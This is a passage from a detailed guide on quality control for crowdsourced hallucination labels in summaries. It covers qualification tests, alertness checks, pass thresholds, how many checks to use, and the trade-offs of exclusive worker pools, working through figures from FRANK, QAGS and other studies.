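The share of guessers among admitted workers depends on who applies as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose 1,000 people take a seven-question test that requires at least six correct answers, and half are careful workers who are 90% accurate while the other half are guessers. About 425 careful workers and 31 guessers pass, so guessers make up 7% of those admitted. If only 100 applicants are careful, about 85 of them pass along with 56 guessers, and guessers make up 40%.

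Bayes' rule gives the share of careful workers among those who pass:

a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × g)

Here a is the share of careful workers among applicants, s is their chance of passing, and g is a guesser's chance of passing. The next table assumes that one applicant in ten is careful and that the requester pays every applicant ten cents a question.

| Pass mark | Guessers among those admitted | Applicants per careful worker admitted | Test fees per careful worker admitted |
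|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 7 | 40% | 12 | $8 |
| 8 of 10 | 35% | 11 | $11 |
| 10 of 10 | 2.5% | 29 | $29 |
| 17 of 20 | 1.3% | 12 | $23 |

The longer test costs less per careful worker than requiring a perfect score on ten questions, because it rejects fewer careful workers. Requiring six correct answers out of seven is cheapest, but the requester then has to find and remove many more guessers during the work.

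### Ability and effort

Guessing is unlikely to explain why most workers in Malon and Zhu's open round were careless. Guessers would outnumber 90%-accurate workers among those who passed a six-of-seven test only if they made up more than 93% of applicants. Many of the careless workers probably read the seven test sentences properly and stopped making the effort once admitted.

A worker who only wants money has reason to take care on the test and then rush the labeling, because the test takes a few minutes and gives access to much more paid work. A harder test would not stop a worker who could pass it. Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows whether people can do the task but does not ensure good work afterwards.

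Test scores are somewhat predictive of later work. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), workers looked for faults in computer programs, and higher test scores were weakly associated with more correct answers later (Kendall's tau of 0.13). Ignoring ties, this means that the worker with the higher test score also did better in the real work in about 57% of pairs of workers, compared with 50% if the scores were useless.

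The number of workers who pass a qualification test but then do poor work varies greatly between projects. QuALITY's researchers invited 45 workers and later removed 11 for low accuracy, most of them after the first or second round. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 145 people passed a test and then marked disease names in medical abstracts, and the researchers blocked only one for repeated poor work. The two projects used different standards for removal, which may explain part of the difference.

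### Paying applicants

Kummerfeld objects to unpaid screening questions because everyone who fails has worked for free. *Markerless Motion Capture in the Crowd* recommends paying for qualification tests to attract more workers, since most tests on Mechanical Turk were unpaid.

*QuALITY* paid $5 for completing its test on a passage of about 3,000 words, and another $5 for passing. That comes to $965, or about $21 per worker admitted. *EgoNormia* paid $1 per applicant, or about $3 per worker admitted. Both sums are modest if the workers stay for hundreds of items, but high for a small one-off job.

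A flat fee may also attract people who want only the fee. Making part of the payment depend on passing, as QuALITY did, gives them less reason to apply. The guaranteed part still needs to be reasonable, because the workers in Huang and colleagues' survey preferred reliable, moderate pay to uncertain, very high pay. On Prolific, the guaranteed part alone would also have to meet the minimum hourly rate.

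### Leaked answers

Workers talk to one another, so they can share the answers to a test that stays the same for months. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that when requesters reuse a small pool of known-answer questions, workers come to recognise and flag them. Malon and Zhu took their questions from FRANK, whose labels are public, so a determined applicant could have looked up the answers.

Leaked answers do the most damage to strict tests. Suppose again that one applicant in ten is careful, and that one guesser in ten has obtained the answers. The share of guessers among those admitted rises from 2.5% to 72% with a pass mark of ten out of ten, and from 40% to 62% with six out of seven. Requiring a perfect score now gives the worse result, because it still excludes most careful workers while everyone with the answers passes.

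A requester can make shared answers less useful by drawing each applicant's questions at random from a larger set. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) used a randomised language quiz partly to defeat automated scripts, although it allowed three tries. If each applicant gets seven questions from a set of 70, someone who has seen another applicant's test will recognise, on average, fewer than one of their own questions. The requester then needs 70 sentences with undisputed labels, and every test should have the same mix of correct and hallucinated sentences so that no applicant can pass by repeating one answer.

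## Alertness checks mixed into the work

Since a qualification test cannot keep workers careful once they are admitted, requesters also scatter alertness checks among the real items.

### Kinds of check

The table gives an example of each common kind of check for the Aldmere story. The last column gives the easiest way to pass each check without comparing the sentence with the article.

| Check | Example | Easiest way to pass |
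|---|---|---|
| Old summary with a unanimous label | "A new pool is due to open on Mill Street in 2028", which earlier workers all marked as an error | Guess |
| Altered sentence | "The council did not vote to close the pool." | Mark every sentence as an error |
| Sentence from another article | "The striker will miss the rest of the season." | Notice the change of subject |
| Copied source sentence, which the worker must mark as correct | "A new pool is due to open beside the railway station in 2028." | Mark nothing as an error |
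| Entity question | "Which of these is not in the article: Mill Street, the railway station or Harbour Road?" | Search the page for the three names |
| Instructed response | "To show that you are reading, mark this sentence as an error." | Read only that sentence |
| Minimum time | 30 seconds per summary | Wait |
| Written reason | "The article puts the new pool beside the station." | Write something vague |

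Old summaries with unanimous labels, which Malon and Zhu used as checks, look just like the real work. But they require an earlier labeling campaign on similar material, and the requester has to pay for a whole extra summary with each check. One check for every four real summaries raises the cost by a quarter. Adding an altered sentence to a real summary costs much less, since the worker has to read that article anyway. A program can also generate as many altered sentences as needed. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which generating checks by program let requesters use more of them without paying more.

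Planted errors can be much easier to spot than real ones. The annotators of *PolERo* (2026), a collection of Romanian political interviews, checked machine-written summaries, 60 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They flagged 58 of the 60 and none of the other summaries. This shows that they were reading, but not whether the other summaries were all correct or contained subtler errors that everyone missed.

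Instructed-response checks are the easiest to write. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three of them into each set of 30 social media posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. These checks are especially weak in summary labelling because a worker can pass them without opening the article.

Passing an instructed-response check also reveals little about judgement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators judged whether German TikTok comments portrayed immigrants negatively. One annotator passed the checks in the qualification test but agreed with the others at an average kappa of only 0.13, so the researchers excluded that person as well. The remaining six passed every check in the main round, so the checks could not distinguish between them.

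Survey researchers have found similar limits. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) warns that people who pass attention checks may not be representative of all attentive people. It discusses a survey experiment with four instructed-response checks. The measured effect was weaker among people who passed at most one check than among those who passed all four, so the checks did measure attention, though imperfectly.

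Liu and colleagues, who modelled bonuses for hidden checks, compared instructed responses with realistic checks in an experiment on Prolific. They asked 90 workers to choose the safer of two chatbot answers to each of nine questions, two of which were checks. For the realistic checks, they chose the two questions for which a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people prefer, made its predictions with the most certainty. Half the workers saw these questions unchanged, and the other half saw them with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. Workers who got both checks right received a bonus worth half their base pay.

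The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven questions:

| Type of check | Workers who passed both checks | Workers who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed response | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic checks separated good workers from poor ones somewhat better. This fits the researchers' advice that checks should have answers that are certain and the same format as the real items. But each half had only 45 workers, and a single answer changed a worker's score by 14 points, so chance could easily explain the four-point advantage. The task also used preference data, with no source text to consult. Realistic checks may have a larger advantage in summary labelling, where they can require the worker to open the article, but this experiment did not test that.

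### The checks in FRANK and QAGS

Pagnoni and colleagues checked FRANK's workers in two ways. For every article, the worker had to say which of three entities did not appear in it. The researchers also added altered sentences to the ends of randomly chosen summaries. They made these by negating a statement, swapping a pronoun, taking a sentence from another article or scrambling the words. They immediately blocked anyone who failed the entity test or got fewer than half of the altered sentences right.

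If one wrong answer to the entity question was enough to block a worker, as the description suggests, only one guesser in 27 would have lasted three articles. But a careful worker who got one entity question in 50 wrong on average would have had only a 36% chance of lasting 50 articles.

The altered sentences covered only some of the errors that workers had to find. None of the four methods replaced one name or number with another, although entity errors were the most common type in FRANK's data. Workers may also have recognized the checks by their position, because 1,000 of the 2,250 summaries had only one sentence and a second would have stood out.

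In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) made most of the workers' pay depend on the checks. They had developed QAGS, a program that generates questions about a summary and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. To test it, they had Mechanical Turk workers label the sentences of 474 summaries, with three workers per summary. Workers had to be in the United States and have at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate.

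Each summary paid $0.15, plus a bonus of $0.85 if the worker passed all of these checks:

- The worker spent at least 30 seconds on the task.
- She marked an exact copy of an article sentence as correct (the positive control).
- She marked a garbled mixture of two article sentences as an error (the negative control).
- She wrote a short explanation of her decision for every summary sentence.

The two controls work well together. A worker who gives the same answer to everything gets one control right and the other wrong, so she never earns the bonus. A worker who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time and earns about 36 cents per summary on average.

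The time limit does little to make guessing unprofitable. A guesser who finished a summary every 30 seconds would earn $43.50 an hour, while a careful worker who took four minutes would earn $15. The written explanations matter more, because if making up plausible reasons slowed the guesser to two minutes per summary, she would earn only about $11 an hour. This assumes that somebody reads the explanations. Wang and colleagues describe their checks as automatic, so a few typed words may have been enough to pass.

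The bonus made up 85% of the pay, close to the 87.5% that the earlier example required to make care worthwhile.

Even with these checks, agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 for summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.34 for one-sentence summaries from a second collection, XSum. XSum's original summaries often contained facts missing from the articles, and the researchers had added the original summary to each article because workers were struggling to identify errors. Both controls were easier to judge than the real sentences. A worker can find a copied sentence by searching the page, and a garbled one often looks wrong by itself, so passing both controls doesn't show that a worker can judge a paraphrase.

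### Setting the threshold

A threshold is the score below which a requester removes a worker or withholds a bonus. If a worker has probability p of getting each check right, independently of the others, her chance of getting exactly k of n checks right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k checks from n. Adding up the chances for all scores below the threshold gives the share of such workers whom the requester would remove.

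| Correct answers required | Removes coin-flippers | Removes 80%-accurate workers | Removes 90%-accurate workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 38% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 7 of 10 | 83% | 12% | 1% |
| 8 of 10 | 95% | 32% | 7% |
| 10 of 20 | 41% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 14 of 20 | 94% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 35 of 50 | 99.7% | 3% | under 0.1% |

With ten checks, a 50% threshold like FRANK's would remove only 38% of workers who guess at random. Using 100 checks would raise that to only 46%, because they get half of the checks right on average. Requiring seven correct answers out of ten would remove 83% of random guessers, but also 12% of workers who are 80% accurate.

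FRANK's threshold was better suited to catching workers who always click "no error". This is the quickest way through the task, because marking an error also requires choosing its type. Such a worker would get every altered sentence wrong and score zero.

The timing of the decision matters as much as the threshold. If a requester recalculates the score after every check and removes anyone below 50%, a worker who gets her first check wrong is removed immediately because her score is zero. Over ten checks, this rule removes 75% of coin-flippers, but also 25% of 80%-accurate workers, most of them at the first check. If the requester waits until all ten checks are complete, the same threshold removes fewer than 1% of the 80%-accurate workers. A requester who wants to act early could pause a worker after a few failures and review her labels before deciding.

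Some requesters set a minimum pass rate for whole groups of annotators. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected people's preferences among chatbot answers, 9.4% of the training tasks were checks. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more. They also organised annotators in groups of 500 and kept each group in training until it had passed at least 85% of its checks overall. A group threshold can reveal a problem with the instructions or a translation that would otherwise look like many separate cases of carelessness.

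### How many checks

The best-known rule of thumb is to use as many checks as the square root of the number of items a worker labels. It comes from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, who studied people estimating quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, some workers consistently guess too high and others too low. The requester uses the checks to measure each worker's bias and then corrects that worker's other answers.

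If a worker answers ℓ items, of which k are checks, the expected squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Adding checks lowers the error by giving the requester a better estimate of the worker's bias, but raises it by leaving fewer answers for the real items. The error is lowest when the number of checks, k, is slightly below √ℓ, where ℓ is the total number of items, including checks. This is about five checks in 25 items, ten in 100 or 20 in 400. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the best number of checks is roughly √(3ℓ), or 17 in 100 items.

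The researchers tested the simple rule on forecasts of 245 American football games, where it worked well. For students' estimates of the prices of household goods, the rule gave too few checks, but following it reduced accuracy only slightly. They also examined a method that estimates workers' reliability from their answers to the real items as well as the checks. This method normally needs fewer checks, about ℓ/√N per worker, where ℓ is the number of answers per worker and N is the total number of real items. With 100 answers per worker and 2,500 real items, that would be two checks. But when the researchers deliberately gave the method a wrong model of the workers, almost half of all items had to be checks.

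Someone collecting labels for summaries usually has a different aim, deciding whether to keep a worker, and the table above is a better guide for that. Requiring correct answers on 14 of 20 checks would catch most guessers while keeping over 90% of workers who are 80% accurate. Under the square-root rule, a worker would reach the twentieth check only after 400 items, and a careless one would have submitted many bad labels by then. With one check in every five items, the worker would reach it after 100.

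It therefore makes sense to use many checks at first and fewer later. The TikTok study did this with its instructed responses, using about ten per 100 comments in the qualification test, five in the pilot and three in the main round. But at three per 100, 20 checks would take almost 670 comments, so a worker who began to rush in the main round could have gone undetected for a long time.

Using too few checks also weakens a bonus as an incentive, because who gets it then depends heavily on luck. For example, a requester might pay $1 for every ten items if the worker gets both of two checks right. A worker who improves her accuracy from 80% to 90% raises her chance of each bonus from 64% to 81%, so she earns $1.70 more on average over 100 items. If the requester instead pays a single $10 bonus for getting at least 17 of 20 checks right over the same 100 items, her chance rises from 41% to 87%,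 and she earns about $4.60 more on average. At 90% accuracy, the two schemes cost the requester roughly the same.

In Liu and colleagues' bonus model, a company that can judge effort only through checks does worse than one that can observe it directly. Because workers adjust their effort to the pass mark, increasing the checks from ten to 100 reduces this loss only by a factor of about 4.5. The researchers recommend between a few tens and a hundred checks, although their own experiment used only two per worker. A job with 20 summaries per worker cannot include that many, so the requester has to rely more on the other controls.

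### Correct sentences among the checks

All of FRANK's altered sentences were errors, so a worker who marked every sentence as an error would have got them all right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), in which people judged a language model's answers, had the same weakness. Its only attention check contained an obvious mistake, so anyone who always chose "Incorrect" would have passed. However, that study also tied pay to overall accuracy, so always choosing "Incorrect" would have lowered a worker's pay.

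Few workers mark every sentence as an error. They are more likely to over-mark by marking any sentence whose content they cannot quickly find in the article. Suppose a worker finds every hallucinated sentence but also marks 30% of the correct ones. Among 100 real sentences, 20 of them hallucinated, she marks 44 as errors, 24 of them wrongly. She still gets a perfect score on planted errors, so a bonus for catching them rewards her over-marking.

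Requesters can prevent this with clean controls, which are correct sentences that the worker must leave unmarked, but they need to score these separately. If the checks are five planted errors and five clean controls, the over-marker gets 8.5 of the ten right on average and has a 97% chance of getting at least seven right. If the requester also requires four of the five clean controls to be right, the over-marker's chance of passing falls to 53%, while a worker who leaves 90% of correct sentences unmarked still has a 92% chance of meeting that requirement. Requesters need more clean controls to catch over-markers more reliably.

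A similar problem occurs with workers who mark too little. In slides for a workshop talk, Ipeirotis (2011) described a worker who put almost all websites in category G. He estimated that the worker correctly labelled 99.9% of the G sites but only 0.8% of the X sites. He warned that an overall error rate is not enough to identify such a worker. The two figures average about 50%, the same as labelling by coin flip.

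Some evidence supports using check items with equal numbers of each correct answer. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues varied this mix for workers who judged search results. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, an even mix gave the best results for individual workers and for majority labels. Those checks showed workers their mistakes, so the mix may have helped by teaching them what to expect. Hidden checks would not have that effect, but an even mix would still stop workers from passing by always giving the same answer, provided the pass threshold is above 50%.

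Clean controls also need to be difficult enough. QAGS used exact copies of article sentences, which even an over-marker would probably leave alone once she found them in the article. A better control for the Aldmere story would be "Three councillors voted against closing the pool." This is correct because the vote was 6 to 3, but the article doesn't use that wording. The requester should first try such sentences on several careful readers, because good workers would be penalised if a clean control were open to dispute.

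### When most workers fail

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, used many of the recommended controls and still got poor labels. They studied machine-written hotel highlights, each a short summary of one attractive feature. Workers compared a highlight with the hotel's description, marked the wrong words and classified the error as incorrect, misleading or not checkable.

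The researchers ran three pilots and then recruited 124 Prolific workers, all native English speakers from Britain or the United States with approval rates above 90%. Each worker judged eight real highlights and two checks, and two workers judged each of the 496 real highlights. Everyone received £8 an hour, and those who passed the checks received another £4.60. The labels cost almost £800, including the pilots.

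Only 24% of the workers passed the alertness checks. One check contained praise for a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River to New Jersey, and it was easy enough that two language models passed it. Workers also often marked passages that had no error. Experts from the hotel business examined 20 marked passages for each of three error types and found no error in 32 of the 60. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 65%. It could also differ for the full set of marks, in which the three types were not equally common.

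The workers seem partly to blame. Someone who has read that a hotel is in Dubai should notice that a mention of the Hudson River is wrong. The bonus was just over a third of the full hourly rate and the rest was guaranteed, so it was also too small to make careful work worthwhile for someone who cares only about money.

But carelessness doesn't explain the over-marking well, because marking words and choosing an error type takes longer than leaving a highlight alone. A worker in a hurry has reason to mark too little. The researchers suspect that workers marked information they couldn't quickly find in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to search the page. Over-marking was worse with longer descriptions, which fits this explanation.

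The error types may have made matters worse. "Misleading" covered subjective questions, such as whether an attraction ten kilometres away is close. Highlights also contained phrases like "a local gem", which the researchers did not count as errors even if the description did not support them. Two careful people could therefore easily mark different words, and the marks of the two workers who judged the same highlight overlapped little. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every mark by one worker overlaps with one by the other, agreement was 0.28 for shorter descriptions and 0.34 for longer ones, even when overlapping marks could have different error types.

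Results from an earlier, simpler task with hotel highlights also suggest that the harder task was partly to blame for the failed checks. In the simpler task, people only had to say whether a highlight contained a hallucination, a contradiction, both or neither. Each highlight had 30 judgements, and 19 to 22 remained after the researchers dropped everyone who had failed a single obvious check, so about two thirds had passed. At that rate, at least 44% would be expected to pass two such checks, and more if the same people tended to fail both. In the harder task, only 24% did. The comparison is rough because the people and the checks were different, but lazier workers alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

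Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements. This one campaign cannot support so broad a conclusion, because they did not try a simpler labelling scheme on the same texts or keep only the workers who had done well. Their results show that a bonus and two checks are not enough to get reliable labels when workers find the task confusing.

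Workers who pass their checks can also label poorly when the source is long. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Mechanical Turk workers compare summary sentences with passages of about 3,000 words from novels. Workers had to pass a test that resembled the task. Hidden checks made up 5% to 10% of the items, and the researchers rejected any submission that failed them. Even so, when judging whether a sentence was faithful to the passage, the majority label of three workers matched the experts' label only 67.8% of the time.

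If most workers fail the checks, the requester can find out why by giving the same batch, checks included, to a few people known to be careful and paying them for as long as they need. If these people pass easily and agree with one another, the requester needs better workers or stronger incentives. If they also fail or disagree, replacing the workers won't help, and the requester should shorten the source texts, simplify the error types or replace the checks.

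## Restricting the work to an exclusive pool

Once alertness checks have identified careful workers, a requester can form an exclusive pool, choosing workers by their record and offering later batches only to them. There is little reason to open those batches to everyone. Malon and Zhu used such a pool in their closed rounds.

On Mechanical Turk, requesters could restrict work to a chosen pool with a private qualification, a badge that only its creator could award. According to Amazon's *AssociateQualificationWithWorker*, the requester could give it to workers without waiting for them to apply. The badge could carry a score, and requesters could set a minimum score for later tasks. According to Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers*, ineligible workers could still find and preview a task by default, but the strictest setting hid it from them.

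CloudResearch's *Workers are Telling me they Cannot Take my Study. Why Not?* describes a simpler version, an "Include list" of the only workers who may take part. CloudResearch, which helps researchers recruit workers, recommends adding no other requirements to a follow-up study, because they could exclude a good worker whose approval rate has slipped from 95% to 94.5%.

### What a place in the pool is worth

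Each member of an exclusive pool has much more future work to lose. Suppose a requester wants three workers to label each of 1,000 summaries. Each worker labels ten summaries if 300 workers share the job, and 250 if only 12 share it.

In the earlier example, a worker who could earn $8 an hour elsewhere needs at least 28 summaries left to label before careful work pays better than rushing until she is removed. With only ten, she does better by rushing. With 250, careful work earns her about $83 more than she would make elsewhere in the same time, while rushing earns her $9.33 more.

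This incentive fades once fewer than 28 summaries remain, unless the worker expects another project. It also doesn't work on everyone, since one member of Malon and Zhu's pool began to rush. Their campaign can't show how much the incentive contributed, because the pool's members were already better workers.

### Finding 12 workers among 200

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) built a pool of Mechanical Turk workers to judge machine-written summaries, and they describe the process in detail in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They accepted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

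Applicants first took a qualification task. It taught them six yes-or-no questions about a summary, such as whether all its information appeared in the article, and asked them to restate the instructions in their own words. They then answered the six questions for each of three summaries, and the researchers compared these 18 answers with their own. Applicants who made at most one mistake and passed an instructed-response check in the same task could go on to an endurance task, in which they rated 40 summaries on how well each captured the important information. This took about an hour, and everyone who finished joined the pool.

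| Stage | Workers |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification task | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Also made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Started the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |

The 62 workers who failed the attention check were probably not reading, but many of the next 112 to drop out may have been decent workers. Someone who gets each answer right 90% of the time has only a 45% chance of making at most one mistake in 18. Some questions, such as whether a summary was coherent, were also partly subjective.

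Recruitment cost $514 including fees, or about $43 per pool member. The cost was this low because the researchers paid only $1 for a qualification task that took about half an hour. At Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour, the same procedure would cost about $84 per member before fees.

The endurance task tested whether workers would finish, but not whether they would work carefully. One of the 12 workers submitted most answers in less time than the researchers thought necessary to read the article. They had assumed a reading speed of 130 words a minute, which is slow for silent reading, so the speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness. But this worker's ratings also agreed unusually poorly with the others'. Removing those ratings raised Krippendorff's alpha for the pool from 0.396 to 0.454.

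Three researchers who specialised in machine-written text did the same endurance task, and their alpha was only 0.201. The pool members agreed with one another more than the experts did, on a question the researchers considered the most subjective of the six.

### Agreement and correctness on a later task

Zhang and colleagues then gave the pool a different task. Workers compared a machine-written summary with a reference summary and scored, from 1 to 5, how much of the information in each also appeared in the other. This measures information coverage, which is related to hallucination but distinct from it. A sentence could be faithful to the article and still lower the score because the reference summary left that fact out.

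The researchers gave the same task to eight workers recruited through CloudResearch and to 276 Mechanical Turk workers who had met only the basic entry requirements. They also filtered the second group afterwards with MACE, a program that estimates workers' reliability from their labels.

| Workers | Average number per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive pool | 8 | 0.534 |
| CloudResearch | 8 | 0.513 |
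| Basic requirements, after filtering with MACE | 2.4 | 0.380 |
| Basic requirements only | 20 | 0.080 |

Practice may explain some of the gap between 0.534 and 0.080, since each pool member completed all 30 items, while the 276 others averaged about two. Stricter filtering raised alpha to 0.754 but left 12 of the 30 items with no labels and the rest with an average of 1.2 workers each.

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of this task at $27 per pool worker, $31 per CloudResearch worker and $175 per worker who remained after filtering. Filtering is expensive because the requester also pays for the labels it discards. But the $27 excludes the $514 spent on recruiting the pool. Including it raises the cost to about $91 for each of the eight pool members who finished, roughly three times the CloudResearch figure. A requester would need to reuse the pool for many jobs to recover the recruitment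 cost.

The researchers also compared 50 randomly chosen scores with the median scores of a group of experts. The pool's correlation with the experts was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers, 0.10 for the filtered workers and 0.83 for the language model GPT-4. The pool's 95% confidence interval, from −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide to show how well its members matched expert judgement.

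The pool's figure also seems to be wrong. Its interval is as wide as about ten scores would produce, but the paper lists 50 pairs of scores, which give a correlation of about 0.33, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.55. On that calculation, the pool's scores followed the experts' to some extent, but far less closely than the pool's high agreement might suggest. The experts were also an imperfect standard, since their alpha was only 0.52.

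In some cases the pool and the CloudResearch workers clearly made the same mistake. One reference summary included the remark that chief executives rarely avoid the press, and the machine-written summary was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." The experts gave a median score of 1 when asked whether the reference contained all the information in that sentence. The pool and the CloudResearch workers both gave 5, the score for complete coverage. On two other questions, both groups gave 5 where the experts gave 1 or 2.

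Because the two groups were recruited separately, something in the task or its instructions probably misled them both. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that annotators can agree while misreading ambiguous instructions in the same way. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compared students, crowdworkers and experts, also traces systematic misreadings to unclear guidelines. Zhang and colleagues had tested their pool on yes-or-no questions and stamina, but nobody had checked whether its members understood the new scale.

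### Choosing workers who agree

Selecting workers who agree with one another can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose 20 careful workers label the same 100 sentences. Ten of the sentences include a true detail that isn't in the article, like the first name in Malon and Zhu's "Bob Jones" example. This is an error under the instructions, but 12 workers overlook that rule and mark the ten sentences as error-free. All 20 workers label the other 90 sentences correctly.

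The majority label is now wrong on ten sentences. The 12 workers who overlooked the rule match the majority every time, while the eight who applied it match only 90% of the time. If the requester admits only workers who agree with the majority at least 95% of the time, the pool will contain only workers who overlooked the rule.

In later batches with three workers per sentence, this pool will mislabel every sentence of that kind, yet its workers will agree perfectly. Three workers drawn at random from the original 20 would have mislabelled only about 66% of those sentences.

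Known answers protect against this if they cover the rule in question. For *RiskCueBench* (2026), a benchmark on recognising early signs of danger in videos, researchers chose seven Mechanical Turk workers by comparing their labels for 50 videos with those of experts. Workers needed more than 98% agreement on categories and more than 90% on times and written descriptions. A pool chosen this way can still share the experts' mistakes, but not mistakes that only the crowd makes. The standard is strict, because if each video had one category label, a single wrong answer would have excluded a worker.

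Malon and Zhu's criteria combined both approaches. In their final data, 94.3% of labels matched the majority label, compared with 91% in FRANK. This high agreement is partly due to the selection, because workers who often disagreed with the majority didn't get into the pool.

Selecting workers for agreement also takes a fair number of labels. In Zhang and colleagues' endurance task, agreement between workers became statistically distinguishable from chance only after each worker had given 32 ratings.

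A lasting pool also makes it easier for the requester to test whether members give the same answer when shown a sentence they labelled weeks earlier. Harvey and colleagues report that researchers hypothesise this test could help separate random mistakes from real differences of opinion, but hardly anyone runs it. They cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting such a test.

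### The costs of a small pool

In a pool of eight with three labels per sentence, each member labels 37.5% of the sentences, so personal habits matter more than in a large crowd. Suppose one careful worker in ten marks fair inferences as unsupported. In a large crowd, such workers would form a majority on about 3% of sentences. A pool of eight has a 19% chance of containing at least two of them, and two would outvote the third worker on 11% of the sentences that make fair inferences. Labelling more summaries doesn't reduce this error, because the same people label them.

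Some projects limit each annotator's influence by dividing up the work. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) used trained annotators hired by an outside company. They worked in two independent rounds, and a different person labelled each passage in the second round. A requester with a small pool can at least vary which members work together, so that the same two people don't repeatedly outvote a third.

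A small pool is also slow. Collecting three labels for each of 1,000 summaries takes 250 hours at five minutes per label. Eight people working ten hours a week would need just over three weeks, while 300 people could finish by working less than an hour each. All 12 members of Zhang and colleagues' pool accepted the coverage task, but only eight finished it within a week.

Members also leave, and replacing each one costs $43 or more. Half of the 14 people who passed the qualification task but never joined the pool didn't start the endurance task. Poor pay is likely to make the losses worse, as it did in Auer and colleagues' two-part questionnaire.

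A pool's agreement coefficient also describes only the workers and items that remain. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one of three annotators left most items unlabelled. Restricting the data based on that annotator's behaviour raised a measure of agreement between the other two from 0.38 to 0.49. The researchers warn against treating the higher figure as a corrected value for the whole dataset. Similarly, a high alpha from a hand-picked pool doesn't show that the labelling task is clear to people in general.

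### Careful workers in the minority

A requester who removes workers for disagreeing may lose some of the most careful ones. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified careless workers. In one, 123 people judged whether language was harmful. The other was Huang and colleagues' survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers. Fleisig's team ranked the workers with three methods, including MACE and average Cohen's kappa, and removed the lowest-ranked.

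Removing more than about 5% of workers moved the average answers away from those of the genuine workers, even though 15% to 19% were careless. In the survey data, no method identified careless workers better than assuming there were none. Most careless workers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat the same answer. A worker who always gives the most common answer can agree well with the others, so a filter based on agreement may keep that worker and remove an honest one who disagrees. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as working time and questions with known answers.

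*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates a separate correct answer for each group of workers, so it can treat consistent disagreement between groups as real and scattered disagreement as error. In simulations with 150 workers, 20% of them from a minority group, its estimates of workers' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But each worker's group has to be supplied or inferred, and the model was less accurate for the minority because it had fewer labels from them. In a pool of 12, a 20% minority would be two or three people.

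After reviewing 346 papers, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that majority votes and agreement coefficients suppress legitimate minority views, and that workers who fear losing pay try to guess what the requester wants. An exclusive pool could strengthen that pressure. If members know they may lose their place for disagreeing, they have a reason to give the label they expect others to give.

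Much of this literature concerns questions on which people's values differ, such as whether a comment is offensive. Hallucination labels leave less room for opinion because workers can check the source, but careful readers still disagree about some sentences. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), professional linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries. The linguists judged that 131 of them (17%) had more than one reasonable reading, and that these readings led to different answers about whether the sentence was faithful.

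Outside knowledge causes similar trouble. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket may call the summary sentence supported, while another may think the fact was invented. Ding and colleagues found that about 9% of the sentences in their collection depended on outside knowledge. They gave these sentences a separate label so that annotators did not have to choose between "supported" and "unsupported".

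Written reasons can help a requester decide whether a dissenter should stay in the pool. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* asked annotators to explain their choices, and let each group leave training only when at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality. The study removed more than 350 people for failing several checks, but relied mainly on giving annotators more guidance. In summary labelling, a worker who marks the Nicklaus sentence as hallucinated and writes "the article never mentions the Masters" has plainly read the article, even if both of her colleagues marked the sentence as correct.

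## Monitoring workers after admission and handling the labels of those removed

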